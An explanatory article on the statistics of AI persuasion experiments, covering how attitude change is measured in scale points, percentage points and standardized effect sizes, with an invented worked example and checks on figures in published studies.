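# How studies of AI persuasion measure attitude change, and when their results can be compared

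## What a persuasion experiment records, and the numbers drawn from it

Studies of AI persuasion measure how much text written by an AI system changes what people think or do. Most of these systems are large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Much of the evidence comes from online survey experiments, in which people state an opinion, read a message or chat with a model that argues for one side, and then state their opinion again. Researchers report the results in several units, and the same change of opinion can look large in one unit and modest in another.

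*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders, including elite competitive debaters, in text conversations about UK policy. AI raised people's agreement with a policy by about 13 to 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100, relative to people who had chatted about something non-political. This effect was 4.6 points larger than that of the elite debaters. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it.

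These figures describe largely the same conversations, though the 48% covers only initial opponents in the first two of the paper's studies, and the 4.6 comes from a pool of three studies (in the first study alone, the lead over the debaters is 6.0). The "13" and the "48%" differ because the researchers counted different things, not because more persuasion took place.

The paper's labels add to the confusion because it uses "pp", for percentage points, for both the 4.6-point lead and the 16.5-point gap between AI and human persuaders in the share of opponents won over. The 4.6 is a distance on a slider, and the 16.5 is a difference in how many people changed sides. It is clearer to use "scale points" for movement of the average rating on a 0 to 100 scale, and "percentage points" for a difference between two shares, usually of people.

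### The experiment, step by step

A participant first reads a policy statement and marks how far they agree with it, often on a slider from 0 to 100. Some studies ask one question and others average the answers to several. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), an experiment on whether disclosures weaken a persuasive chatbot, averaged the answers to three questions: whether people supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea (reverse-scored), and whether it would have good consequences. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used one slider with six positions, from 0 to 100 in steps of 20, so participants could not choose the midpoint, 50.

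Asking people for their opinion before the persuasion as well as after it makes estimates of attitude change more precise, but it can also make them too low. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, note that political scientists still mostly ask only afterwards. Researchers have long worried that people who have just given an answer will stick to it, or will guess what the study is about. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested this in six studies and found that repeated ratings tended to give the same results as asking only afterwards, with much more precision. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, later ran a larger test, with six experiments on 13,163 people. They found that repeated ratings shrank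 the measured effects by about 20% on average, but also roughly halved the standard error, which is the typical amount by which chance alone throws an estimate off. They still recommend repeated ratings for most purposes, because a slightly low estimate with little noise is usually closer to the truth than an unbiased one with a lot. Their experiments varied question wording and short pieces of information, so it isn't known whether repeated ratings would also shrink the measured effect of a ten-minute argument with a chatbot by 20%.

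After the first rating, a computer assigns each participant to a group at random. With enough people, the groups are alike on average in everything, including starting opinions and traits that nobody measured, so any later difference between them comes from the treatment or from chance. The groups can differ in size. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of how chatbots influence views on policy, gave each participant a 75% chance of discussing policy with a model and a 25% chance of being assigned to the control group.

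Participants then receive either a fixed message or a conversation meant to persuade them. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) found that most studies use one-way messages, partly because they are easier to test. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported three experiments with 76,977 people that have become a template for later work. It compared a 200-word message with a conversation of two to ten turns, and the conversation moved people 2.9 scale points further with GPT-4o and 3.6 points further with GPT-4.5. Other experiments in the 2024 survey found no advantage for conversation, so a fixed advantage can't be assumed.

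Participants then rate the same statement again, usually straight away, so most headline figures describe opinion minutes after the argument ended. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues followed up with their participants five to ten months later, an effect of 12.9 scale points had fallen to 1.9.

Researchers often have to reverse some of the ratings before computing anything. If a model argues for a policy with some people and against it with others, successful persuasion raises ratings in the first group and lowers them in the second, so the two shifts would offset each other in a plain average. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) therefore replaces a rating with 100 minus that rating wherever the model argued against the statement. A positive change then always means movement toward the model's side.

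Last, a persuasion experiment needs a control group. Without one, researchers would credit the persuader with every change between the two ratings, including changes caused by second thoughts, careless clicking or simply talking to a machine. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had their control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. *DeliberationBench* had its control group talk about travel. This was a sensible precaution because half of the study's twelve topics concerned relations between people and chatbots, and any chat, whatever its subject, might have changed minds about those.

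What Liu and Zhang call a within-subject design can look similar on paper, but each person receives both conditions, one after the other, and gives a rating after each. This works well for comparing two wordings of a question but poorly for persuasion, because someone who has already heard the case for a policy can't then serve as their own untreated control. Liu and Zhang show that pooling both rounds gives the right answer only if the average carryover from the first round is the same in both orders. Otherwise the estimate is off by half the difference between the two averages. The before-and-after design avoids this problem because each person receives only one condition on a given issue.

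### From ratings to an effect

At the end of the experiment, the researcher has a spreadsheet with two ratings per person and a column for the group. The average (the sum of the ratings divided by the number of people) measures where a group stands. The standard deviation, or SD, measures how spread out the ratings are, and is roughly the typical distance of a rating from the average. Researchers compute it by squaring each rating's distance from the average, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Ratings of a policy that splits the public into enthusiasts and bitter opponents have a larger SD than ratings of one that everybody finds mildly acceptable, even if both average 50.

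The treatment effect is the average outcome of the people who received the persuasive message minus the average outcome of the comparison group. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues define persuasion this way, as the difference between the groups' average opinions after the conversation. Many studies estimate the effect with a regression, a statistical model that uses the first rating to compare people who started with similar opinions. This reduces noise without changing the quantity being estimated.

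A change score is a person's second rating minus their first. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* uses it as the main outcome of its second study and compares it between people who had and had not received a warning about the AI. That comparison yields a treatment effect. Readers can easily confuse this with an average change score, which does not measure a treatment effect on its own.

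The disclosure experiment shows the difference between an average change score and a treatment effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report that support rose by 12.6 points in their control group, whose members argued with the persuasive chatbot but saw no disclosure. The 12.6 is an average change score, because the experiment had no group that had not been exposed to persuasion whose change could be subtracted from it. The treatment effect in this experiment measures the effect of the disclosure. Participants who were told about the chatbot's persuasive aim and instructions gave final ratings 6.8 points lower than those who were not.

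An average effect also doesn't show how the change was distributed among people. A gain of 9 points could mean that everyone moved by 9, or that three people in ten moved by 30 and the rest didn't change. Change scores give some hint of which is closer to the truth, but each score mixes persuasion with normal variation in how people answer, and nobody can observe what the same person would have said in the other group.

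Estimates usually come with a 95% confidence interval. The interval for the 4.6-point lead over elite debaters runs from 3.1 to 6.1 points. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The interval accounts for chance in who took part and which group they were assigned to. It does not account for the choice of issues, control group or type of participant, which can change a result by more than the interval's width.

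### Four families of metric

Researchers calculate four kinds of number from the same spreadsheet. Scale points measure how far the average rating moved, as in the 13 to 14 points above. Standardized mean differences divide that distance by the spread of opinion, so that results from a 0 to 100 slider and a 1 to 7 scale can be expressed in the same unit. Shares of people are the percentages who take a given position. For example, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, converted a five-point scale into "supports" or "does not support" and found that AI raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, against 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. Win rates and odds compare two persuaders or two conditions by how often, or by what factor, one comes out ahead. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*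 (2025) reports an odds ratio of 1.46 for moving toward the model's side on gun control.

### An invented experiment

The arithmetic is easier to check with an invented study, because real studies differ in so many ways at once. Suppose researchers ask people to rate a policy from 0 to 100, then randomly assign them to an unrelated chat, a conversation with a human persuader, or a conversation with an AI persuader. The results are as follows.

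| Group | Average before | Average after | SD, before and after | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (unrelated chat) | 50 | 50 | 27 | – |
| Human persuader | 50 | 55 | 27 | +5 |
| AI persuader | 50 | 59 | 27 | +9 |

In every group, the correlation between the before and after ratings is 0.9. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and 0.9 means that people who started out more favourable than others almost always finished more favourable too. The control group's average does not move in this example, so the average change score in each persuaded group equals the treatment effect. In real studies the control group's average sometimes moves, and then the two numbers differ.

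The invented effects are realistic. The AI's +9 falls within the range of 8.6 to 11.8 scale points that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated in the last of their three experiments for the standard versions of four leading models of the time. The human figure is close to the 4.7 points that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found for ordinary online workers acting as persuaders. Their newer AI models did better than +9, so the invented AI is about as persuasive as models from 2025, not those from 2026.

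The SD also comes from real data. Among the 1,500 people in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure experiment, the SD of the average of three questions was 25.7 before the conversation and 27.1 after it. The SDs of the individual questions were higher, between 27.3 and 30.0, because averaging several answers smooths out some of the noise in each. A study that uses one slider will therefore tend to have a larger SD than one that averages three, even if both ask the same people about the same policy.

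The correlation of 0.9 is more of a guess. The regression in the disclosure experiment implies about 0.66 (a slope of 0.70, times 25.7, divided by 27.1), but everyone in that experiment had just argued with a chatbot. Some people yield more than others, which changes how they rank and lowers the correlation, so it should be higher in a group that nobody tried to persuade. Answers to the three questions were consistent enough (a reliability of about 0.9, where 1 would mean no random error) that two rounds of answers would correlate at around 0.9 if nobody's real opinion changed and the errors in the two rounds were unrelated. So 0.9 is plausible for the control group and probably too high for the other two groups.

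The correlation between first and final ratings makes the estimate more precise. With 1,000 people in each group, a researcher who looked only at the final ratings would report an AI effect of 9 scale points, with a confidence interval from 6.6 to 11.4. Adjusting for the first rating leaves the estimate at 9 but narrows the interval to between 8.0 and 10.0. If the correlation were 0.66, the adjusted estimate would still be 9, with an interval from 7.2 to 10.8.

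The invented ratings are also simplified to follow a normal distribution, a symmetrical bell curve in which about two thirds of people lie within one SD of the average. For the control group, that means between 23 and 77. Real ratings can't fit this curve perfectly. With an average of 50 and an SD of 27, it puts about 3% of people below 0 and another 3% above 100, but the slider runs only from 0 to 100, so real respondents with views that strong have to stop at the ends. A slider with six positions produces no smooth curve at all. This hardly matters for averages. It matters more when estimating how many people are just below the midpoint, and later sections test the assumption there.

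## Points moved on an agreement scale

Most studies of AI persuasion report their results in scale points, like the AI's +9 in the invented experiment. A result from a 1 to 5 or 1 to 7 scale needs converting before anyone can compare it with that 9.

### Putting any scale on 0 to 100

To convert a rating, subtract the lowest possible rating, divide by the range of the scale, and multiply by 100:

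rescaled rating = (rating − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum) × 100

On a scale from 0 to 100, a 4 from a 1-to-5 scale becomes (4 − 1) ÷ 4 × 100, or 75, and a 4 from a 1-to-7 scale becomes 50. An effect is the difference between two averages, so the minimum cancels out and only the range matters for the conversion. The same is true of standard deviations. The table shows how large the invented effects would be on other scales.

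| Original scale | One step, in scale points | Human effect (+5), in steps | AI effect (+9), in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 16.7 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Slider with six stops | 20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 1 to 5 | 25 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| No or yes | 100 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Each person can only move in whole steps, so an average change of 0.36 of a step could mean, for example, that 36 people in 100 moved up one step and the rest stayed put.

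Converting a shift in agreement to a 0–100 scale requires dividing it by the original scale's range, not its number of options. A scale from 1 to 5 has five options but a range of four, so a shift of 0.36 equals 9 points out of 100. Dividing by five, an easy mistake, would give 7.2. On a seven-point scale, the same mistake understates the effect by a seventh.

The conversion assumes that "somewhat agree" is exactly halfway between "neither" and "strongly agree", but respondents may not place it there. If moving from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree" takes a larger change of opinion than moving from "neither" to "somewhat agree", the converted number will still treat the two changes as equal.

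### Two meanings of "pp"

Both the debater study and the study of 707 political issues by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report scale points as "percentage points". In the July 2025 preprint of the second study, the researchers also called the rating scale itself a "percentage point scale". The term has some logic, since a point on a 0 to 100 slider is 1% of the slider's length, but most readers know percentage points from polls and elections, where they measure shares of people.

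In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, percentage points measure the share of participants who signed a real petition. A conversation with AI raised that share by 12.8 points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, or roughly 13 and 20 extra signatures per 100 people. In their introduction, the researchers cite earlier effects on attitudes of "10 percentage points" or more, and say that comparable effects on behaviour would strengthen the case that AI persuasion matters. But ten points on an attitude slider can't be compared directly with ten more signatures per 100 people. The study's own attitude results don't provide a comparison in points either, because the researchers measured attitudes on seven-point scales and reported the effects in standard deviations.

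An average shift of 9 points on a 0-to-100 agreement scale doesn't show how many people changed sides. If everyone moved from 20 to 29, nobody crossed the midpoint, whereas everyone did if they all moved from 45 to 54. Scale points are equivalent to percentage points of people changing sides only when the question has two answers. If "no" is scored as 0 and "yes" as 100, the average rating is the percentage of people who said yes.

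Researchers can easily avoid this ambiguity by naming the scale. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 7,996 people rate political propositions before and after reading short opinion paragraphs. Paragraphs written with AI help moved readers 1.41 points further than paragraphs people had written alone. The researchers report this as a shift on a 0 to 100 scale, without using "pp".

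### An average of 9.4 points

The best-known result in this unit comes from a paper Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran three experiments with 42,357 UK adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The total of 76,977 participants is higher because it counts people again if they came back for another experiment.

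Each participant rated three statements about a political issue and explained their view in writing before talking with one of 19 language models. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight instructions, ranging from "be as persuasive as you can" to detailed strategies such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. In some conversations the model also had information about the participant.

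The average effect was 9.4 scale points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive, based on the AI model, instructions and training used, the effect was 15.9 points.

The 9.4-point figure is an average over whatever the researchers chose to test, so it doesn't measure how persuasive AI is in general. In the second and third experiments, effects ranged from 5.9 points for a small Llama model that can run on a laptop to 12.7 points for a version of GPT-4o with an added system for choosing its most persuasive replies. The average would have been lower if the researchers had run more conversations with small models.

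Scale points work well for comparisons within a study like this one, because the questions, the scale and the type of participant stay the same. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with the basic instruction. Ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points.

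### "41% more persuasive"

Researchers often turn a difference in points into a percentage by dividing the gap between two effects by the smaller effect. In the invented experiment, the AI's effect of 9 points is 4 points larger than the human's 5, so they would call the AI "80% more persuasive" (4 divided by 5).

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues describe a conversation with GPT-4o as 41% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. The conversation moved people 2.94 points further than the message, whose published effect is 6.1 points. But 2.94 divided by 6.1 is 48%, or 49% with the unrounded 6.05 from the supplement. A figure of 41% would require a message effect of about 7.2 points, which they don't report. The equivalent claim for GPT-4.5 is correct, since the conversation's additional 3.60 points are 52% of the message's 6.9-point effect. The published paper improves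 on the preprint, whose main text gave both percentages without the message effects needed to check them.

The conversation's lead also depended heavily on when the researchers measured it. When they contacted participants in the GPT-4o comparison again a month later, the effect of the conversation had fallen to 3.17 points and that of the message to 3.00. The conversation was then about 6% more persuasive, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance.

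The abstract of the same paper states that training for persuasion increased persuasiveness "by as much as 51%". This matches the result for the small Llama model, whose effect rose from 5.93 to 8.97 points when a second model scored its possible replies and chose the one most likely to persuade. The same technique took the largest Llama model from 7.64 to 9.76, a gain of 28%, and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o from 11.76 to 12.74, a gain of 8%. In points, the three gains were 3.0, 2.1 and 1.0. The technique helped the small model most, but the percentages exaggerate the difference because it started from a lower base.

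A percentage comparison means little when the base is very small. The weakest model in the study, a version of Qwen with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had an effect of 1.24 points. The largest Llama model had an effect of 8.70 points in the same experiment, which makes it 602% more persuasive. But the confidence interval for Qwen runs from −0.02 to 2.51. If Qwen's true effect were 2.51, the Llama model would be 247% more persuasive, and if it were zero, the percentage would be undefined. The difference in points varies much less, from about 6 to 9 over the same range.

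Even when effects are of ordinary size, uncertainty in the human persuader's effect can greatly change the AI's percentage advantage over it. In the invented example, with 1,000 people per group, the human's effect of 5 points has an interval of about 4 to 6. If the AI's effect is exactly 9 points, its advantage could be anywhere from 50% to 125%.

A percentage change in the average rating itself is worse, because it depends on where the scale starts. On a scale from 0 to 100, the invented AI group finished at 59 and the control group at 50, so a paper could report that AI "increased agreement by 18%". On a scale from 1 to 5, the same averages are 3.36 and 3.00, an increase of 12%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the increase is 13.5%. Dividing one effect by another avoids this problem, since 9 over 5 and 0.36 over 0.20 both give 1.8.

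### What the answer format changes

A question with five labelled options usually measures average persuasion about as well as a slider from 0 to 100, even though only the slider can record a move from 62 to 66. Suppose the invented participants' opinions follow the bell curve, and everyone picks the available answer closest to their opinion. The AI's measured effect is then 8.4 points on the slider, 8.5 on a five-option question and 8.4 on a slider with six stops. Almost all of the shortfall from 9 comes from people whose opinions lie beyond the ends of the scale. Rounding makes little difference to the average, because people who start just below a cut-off move up a whole step, which makes up for those whose opinions shift without reaching a cut-off.

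This depends on opinions being spread out. If everyone moved from 50 to 59, a five-option question would show no change, since 50 would still be the nearest answer. Respondents also don't just round to the nearest option. A label such as "strongly agree" can put off someone who would drag a slider to 90, and labels differ between studies. When Röttger and colleagues asked their writers for an opinion, they labelled the middle of the slider "ambivalent", which isn't quite the same as having no opinion.

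Some researchers use a scale with no midpoint. In *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) used a six-position slider to measure the attitudes of 403 Americans who debated a chatbot introduced as either American or Chinese. The chatbot was always GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's view. The researchers reversed ratings where necessary so that higher numbers meant more agreement with the chatbot's side. Average agreement rose from 25.4 to 35.8.

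That rise of 10.4 points is about half a stop, the same average as if half the participants had moved one stop and the rest hadn't moved. Since the chatbot always took the opposing side, everyone started at 0, 20 or 40. Someone at 40 who became unsure had no neutral option, so they could either stay at 40 or move to 60 and appear to have switched sides. The 10.4 isn't directly comparable to the 9.4 in *Science*, although the two are close. The 10.4 is an average change score, measured without a control group that wasn't exposed to persuasion, and it covers only people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position.

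The number of questions also matters, though mostly for precision. If persuasion moves all the answers equally, three questions should give the same effect in scale points as one, with less noise. But persuasion might move some answers more than others. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, for example, asked about both support for a policy and its likely consequences. A chatbot that argues mainly from evidence about consequences could change people's answers about consequences more than their support. A study that asked only about support would then report a smaller effect from the same conversation. Röttger and colleagues reused the three-question scale from the 2025 experiments, which at least removes this source of difference between the two studies.

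### What a point is worth

The main argument for reporting raw points is that they are easy to understand. Anyone who has used a slider can picture a move from 50 to 59. Calculating a change in points also doesn't require a standard deviation, which varies with the mix of people in the sample and which papers don't always report. If two studies ask similar people the same question on the same scale, subtracting one effect from the other is probably the best way to compare them.

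A point may not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI's lead over human persuaders among people with different starting opinions. AI led by 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial support for the policy, and by 3.7 points among those at the 75th. AI may really have a bigger advantage with sceptics, but the researchers point out that people who already agreed had less room to move. Someone who starts at 92 can gain at most 8 points, so an AI that could otherwise move them by 13 points and a debater who could move them by 8 would get the same result.

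Researchers can limit this problem by choosing issues on which opinion is not already lopsided. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues chose ten issues with moderate public support for the opening part of their first experiment. The average then has room to move, but not every individual does, since an issue with an average of 50 can still have many people at 95.

A point may also not be worth the same on two different questions. In the debater experiments, AI's lead over humans ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across ten policies. AI may have had much better arguments than people on some policies, or opinions on those policies may have been loosely held, so that any advantage in argument moved the slider further. The points alone aren't enough to separate these explanations.

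The spread of people's initial ratings also matters. If almost everyone starts by rating a policy between 40 and 60, an average person who moves up 9 points passes most of the people who started above them. In the invented experiment, where the standard deviation is 27, the same move takes them past only about a quarter of those people.

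## Effects expressed in standard deviations

In the invented experiment, dividing the AI's effect of 9 points by the standard deviation of 27 gives a standardized mean difference of 0.33. Dividing the human persuader's effect of 5 points by the same standard deviation gives 0.19.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the AI's effect is 0.54 points and the SD is 1.62. Dividing the effect by the SD again gives 0.33, so researchers don't need to convert the scale first. But the result also depends on the SD, and there are several SDs to choose from.

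### Cohen's d, Hedges' g and Glass's delta

The most common version is Cohen's d, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen:

d = (average of persuaded group − average of control group) ÷ pooled SD

The pooled SD combines the spread within the two groups, with more weight on the larger group. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each group,

pooled SD = √{[(n₁ − 1) × SD₁² + (n₂ − 1) × SD₂²] ÷ (n₁ + n₂ − 2)}

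Both groups in the invented experiment have an SD of 27, so the pooled SD is 27 too.

In small samples, d tends to come out slightly too large. Hedges' g corrects for this by multiplying d by a number just below 1. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the usual approximation, in which N is the number of people in both groups together:

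g = d × [1 − 3 ÷ (4N − 9)]

With 10 people per group, the multiplier is 0.958, which reduces the hypothetical effect from 0.33 to 0.32. With 1,000 per group, it is 0.9996, so d and g are practically the same in experiments of that size.

Glass's delta divides by the SD of the control group alone. This helps when persuasion changes the spread of opinion as well as the average. Suppose the AI moves three people in ten by 30 points and the rest not at all, regardless of where they started. The average still rises by 9 points, but the SD of the treatment group grows from 27 to 30.3. The pooled SD is then 28.7, which gives a d of 0.31, while Glass's delta stays at 0.33. Some researchers also use the name Glass's delta when they divide by the SD of the ratings people gave before the treatment.

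### Which standard deviation?

Whether researchers divide by the spread of people's opinions or by the spread of their changes in opinion matters far more than the choice between d, g and delta, which rarely matters much in a large experiment. Someone who moves from 10 to 12 and someone who moves from 90 to 92 have very different opinions but the same change score. Change scores therefore usually vary less than ratings when people answer the same question twice within minutes.

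If the first and final ratings have the same SD, and r is the correlation between them, then

SD of change scores = SD × √[2 × (1 − r)]

In the invented experiment, r is 0.9, so the SD of the change scores is 27 × √0.2, or about 12.1. Dividing 9 by this SD gives about 0.75, more than twice the original 0.33, although the data and the amount of persuasion are the same.

Something similar happens when a regression adjusts for the first rating. The regression predicts each person's final rating from their first, and the residual SD measures how far the actual ratings typically fall from the predictions:

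residual SD = SD × √(1 − r²)

This comes to 11.8 points in the invented experiment, and 9 divided by 11.8 is 0.76. Converting the ordinary d into either of the other versions requires only the correlation:

d based on change scores = d ÷ √[2 × (1 − r)]

d based on residuals = d ÷ √(1 − r²)

*Standardized effect sizes are far from “Standardized”* (Harrer, Miguel and colleagues, 2025) sets out the relationships behind these formulas. The formulas are exact only if the SD is the same before and after and the correlation is the same in both groups. The table applies them to the invented 9-point effect.

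| Correlation between first and final ratings | d using SD of final ratings | d using SD of change scores | d using residual SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

The disclosure experiment implies a correlation of 0.66, and 0.36 is the median in a review of psychiatric trials that Harrer and colleagues cite. Patients in such trials often wait weeks or months between their first and second answers. Participants in AI persuasion experiments typically answer again within the hour, which keeps the correlation high and makes the choice of SD matter more than it usually does in psychiatric trials.

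The choice of SD can matter a great deal in psychiatry too. Harrer and colleagues recalculated the average effect of psychotherapy on depression from 395 trials. The effect was 0.78 when they divided by the SD of the final scores. When they divided by the SD of the change scores, it was 0.65 if they assumed a correlation of 0.2 between baseline and final scores, and 1.24 if they assumed 0.8. They had to assume a correlation because trials rarely report it.

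In the disclosure experiment, telling people about the chatbot's aim and instructions lowered their final ratings by 6.77 points, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report as a d of 0.25. They divided by 27.1, the standard deviation (SD) of everyone's final ratings. Dividing by the residual SD from their regression, 19.4, would have given 0.35.

The same paper has a second, smaller inconsistency. Before collecting the data, the researchers decided to treat the "AI-generated" label as having no meaningful effect if they could rule out effects larger than 3.7 points. They describe this limit as a d of 0.15, based on an SD of 24.5 from a pilot study. With the SD they later found, it is 0.14. The difference is trivial, but it means the paper's 0.15 and 0.25 are in slightly different units.

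Readers can't always tell from an effect's name which SD researchers used. In the petition study, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues report attitude effects of 0.15 and 0.18 as "standardized change scores", but they divided by the SD of the first ratings, not the SD of the changes. Their effects were calculated more like the invented 0.33 than the 0.75.

The larger versions of d are valid answers to a different question. Lakens illustrates this with ratings of two films, which average 8.7 and 7.7 out of 10. If two separate groups of ten people gave the ratings, d is 1.13. If the same ten people rated both films, dividing by the SD of the differences between each person's two ratings gives 1.50, even though the averages still differ by one point. The second figure is useful for planning sample sizes. To have a 95% chance of detecting the difference, a new study would need about 44 people if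 each rated one film, but only 8 if each rated both.

Lakens describes two camps among researchers. One wants an effect size that stays the same across study designs, and considers the 1.50 an overestimate. The other cares mainly about whether a test detects the effect, and treats differences between people as irrelevant noise. The first camp has the better argument for comparing how persuasive two systems are, because a more precise experiment doesn't make the AI more persuasive.

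Researchers can follow this advice without losing precision by adjusting for the first rating when they estimate the effect in points, then dividing the estimate by the ordinary SD. In the invented experiment, this gives a d of 0.33 with a confidence interval of about 0.30 to 0.37.

Readers can often work out which SD a paper used by dividing the effect in points by the reported d. An effect of 9 points with a d of 0.75 implies an SD of 12. That would be very narrow for opinions about a contested policy on a 0 to 100 slider, so it is probably the SD of change scores or residuals.

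The problem is harder to spot when a paper doesn't report d and someone else calculates it from a t-statistic, which is an effect divided by its standard error. For a simple comparison of two groups, d = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). But if t comes from a regression that adjusts for the first rating, the same formula gives the residual version of d. In the invented experiment, t is 17.1 after adjustment, so the formula gives a d of 0.76.

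### Three ways to change d without changing the persuasion

Even if every study divides by the SD of the final ratings, the same change in ratings can produce different values of d. In the three examples below, the message raises everyone's rating by 9 points.

Suppose first that the researchers recruit only people who start below 50. These people have more similar views than the whole public, and the SD of their final ratings is about 18.8 if opinions follow the bell curve. The standardized effect is then 0.48 instead of 0.33. Dividing by the SD of their first ratings, 16.3, would raise it to 0.55. An experiment that recruits only opponents of a policy, or only believers in a conspiracy theory, will therefore tend to report a larger d than one that recruits everyone. Baguley (2009), in *Standardized or simple effect size*, treats this as range restriction. Recruiting only people with extreme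 views on both sides would lower d, because it increases the SD.

An unreliable question lowers d because random error in the answers adds to their spread. Suppose the invented rating is an average of three equally good questions and has a reliability of 0.9. Each question alone would have a reliability of about 0.75 and an SD of 29.6, so a study that asked only one would report a d of 0.30. In the disclosure experiment, the SDs of the single questions exceeded the SD of the combined rating by almost as much.

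Baguley corrects for unreliability by dividing d by the square root of the reliability, which turns both the 0.33 and the 0.30 into 0.35. The uncorrected values differ only slightly, but they would differ much more if the researchers had divided by the SD of the change scores, because random error also lowers the correlation between the two ratings. If that correlation fell from 0.9 to 0.75, the change-score version of d would drop from 0.75 to 0.43.

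The same change in attitude also gives a lower d on divisive issues, because opinions on them are more spread out. Suppose half the public averages 20 on a policy and the other half averages 80, with an SD of 15 within each camp. The SD across the whole public is 33.5, so the 9-point effect has a d of 0.27. If researchers analyse the camps separately, they will find a d of 0.60 in each. The message can therefore appear to work much better within each camp than overall, even though everybody moved by the same amount.

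*Under my umbrella* (Fünderich, Beinhauer and Renkewitz, 2025) shows that when a rating scale has fixed ends, the largest possible SD depends on the average rating. On a 0 to 100 scale it is √[average × (100 − average)], which is 50 when the average is 50 and 30 when the average is 90. A 9-point rise therefore has a d of at least 0.18 if it goes from 50 to 59, and at least 0.30 if it goes from 85 to 94.

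Near the top of a scale, an effect can be smaller in points but larger in d. People there have little room to move up, which reduces the effect in points, but their answers also bunch together, which lowers the SD and raises d. Fünderich and colleagues give the example of a two-point difference on a seven-point scale. If both groups have an SD of 1.5, d is 1.33. If everyone in the treated group picks the highest answer, that group's SD falls to 0 and d rises to 1.89.

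### The dispute over standardizing

The main argument for dividing by an SD is that researchers need a common unit to pool studies that measure similar outcomes in different ways. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* (2020) mostly criticises the practice, but it also reviews the arguments in favour. Unlike a t-statistic or a p-value, d doesn't grow or shrink just because a study has more participants, which makes it useful for planning new experiments. Harrer and colleagues add that health professionals are more likely to interpret standardized differences correctly than raw ones, and that standardized effects may agree somewhat better across studies.

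Critics object that standardizing mixes the size of an effect with the variability of the sample. Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986) made this case in an epidemiology journal, in *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*. Those measures also depend on the SDs of a particular sample. Baguley applies the objection to d, because the size of the effect and the variability of the sample are both worth knowing, but d combines them in one number. A d of 0.25 could be a 9-point effect in a sample with an SD of 36, or a 3-point effect in a sample with an SD of 12.

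Standardizing can reverse the order of two results. Baguley cites an experiment on how much ignoring a sound slows people's later response to it. The delay was 86 milliseconds for older adults and 53 for younger ones. But the older adults' response times varied more, so their d was 0.58 and the younger group's was 0.83. A persuasion study could produce the same reversal if it compared a divisive issue with one on which most people roughly agree.

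Researchers can correct d for unreliable questions and unusual samples, but Baguley argues that the corrected d is at best as good as the simple difference between averages. The corrections also require information that papers often don't report, and researchers frequently apply the wrong one.

Baguley accepts that standardizing may be justified when studies measure similar things in different units, but he adds that expressing scores as a percentage of the maximum possible may work better even then. For agreement scales, this means converting scores to a 0 to 100 scale. Most AI persuasion studies use agreement scales, so they need d less than depression studies do, because depression questionnaires differ in content as well as length. The conversion doesn't help if one study measures agreement with a policy and another measures, say, how many minutes people spend reading about it.

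One reply to the critics is to standardize with a fixed reference value for each scale instead of each study's own SD, as Harrer and colleagues suggest. This value would be estimated from data outside the individual trial. If every study with a 0 to 100 agreement scale divided its effect by 27, all three examples above would have a d of 0.33, regardless of who took part or how divisive the issue was.

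That solves the problem, but when all the studies use the same scale, it is equivalent to reporting points. It helps when studies use different scales, each with its own reference SD. AI persuasion researchers would also have to agree on which people and issues the reference should represent. A separate reference for each issue would bring back the difference between divisive and less divisive issues.

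Jung and Aloe (2025), in *Standardized Mean Differences*, propose recalculating the effects as if every study had the same relative variability (the SD divided by the average) to see how much the SDs affect the results. This ratio is awkward for agreement scales because the average depends on where the numbering starts. In the invented control group, the ratio is 0.54 on a 0 to 100 scale but 0.41 on a 1 to 7 scale, so researchers would need to convert all the scales to the same range first.

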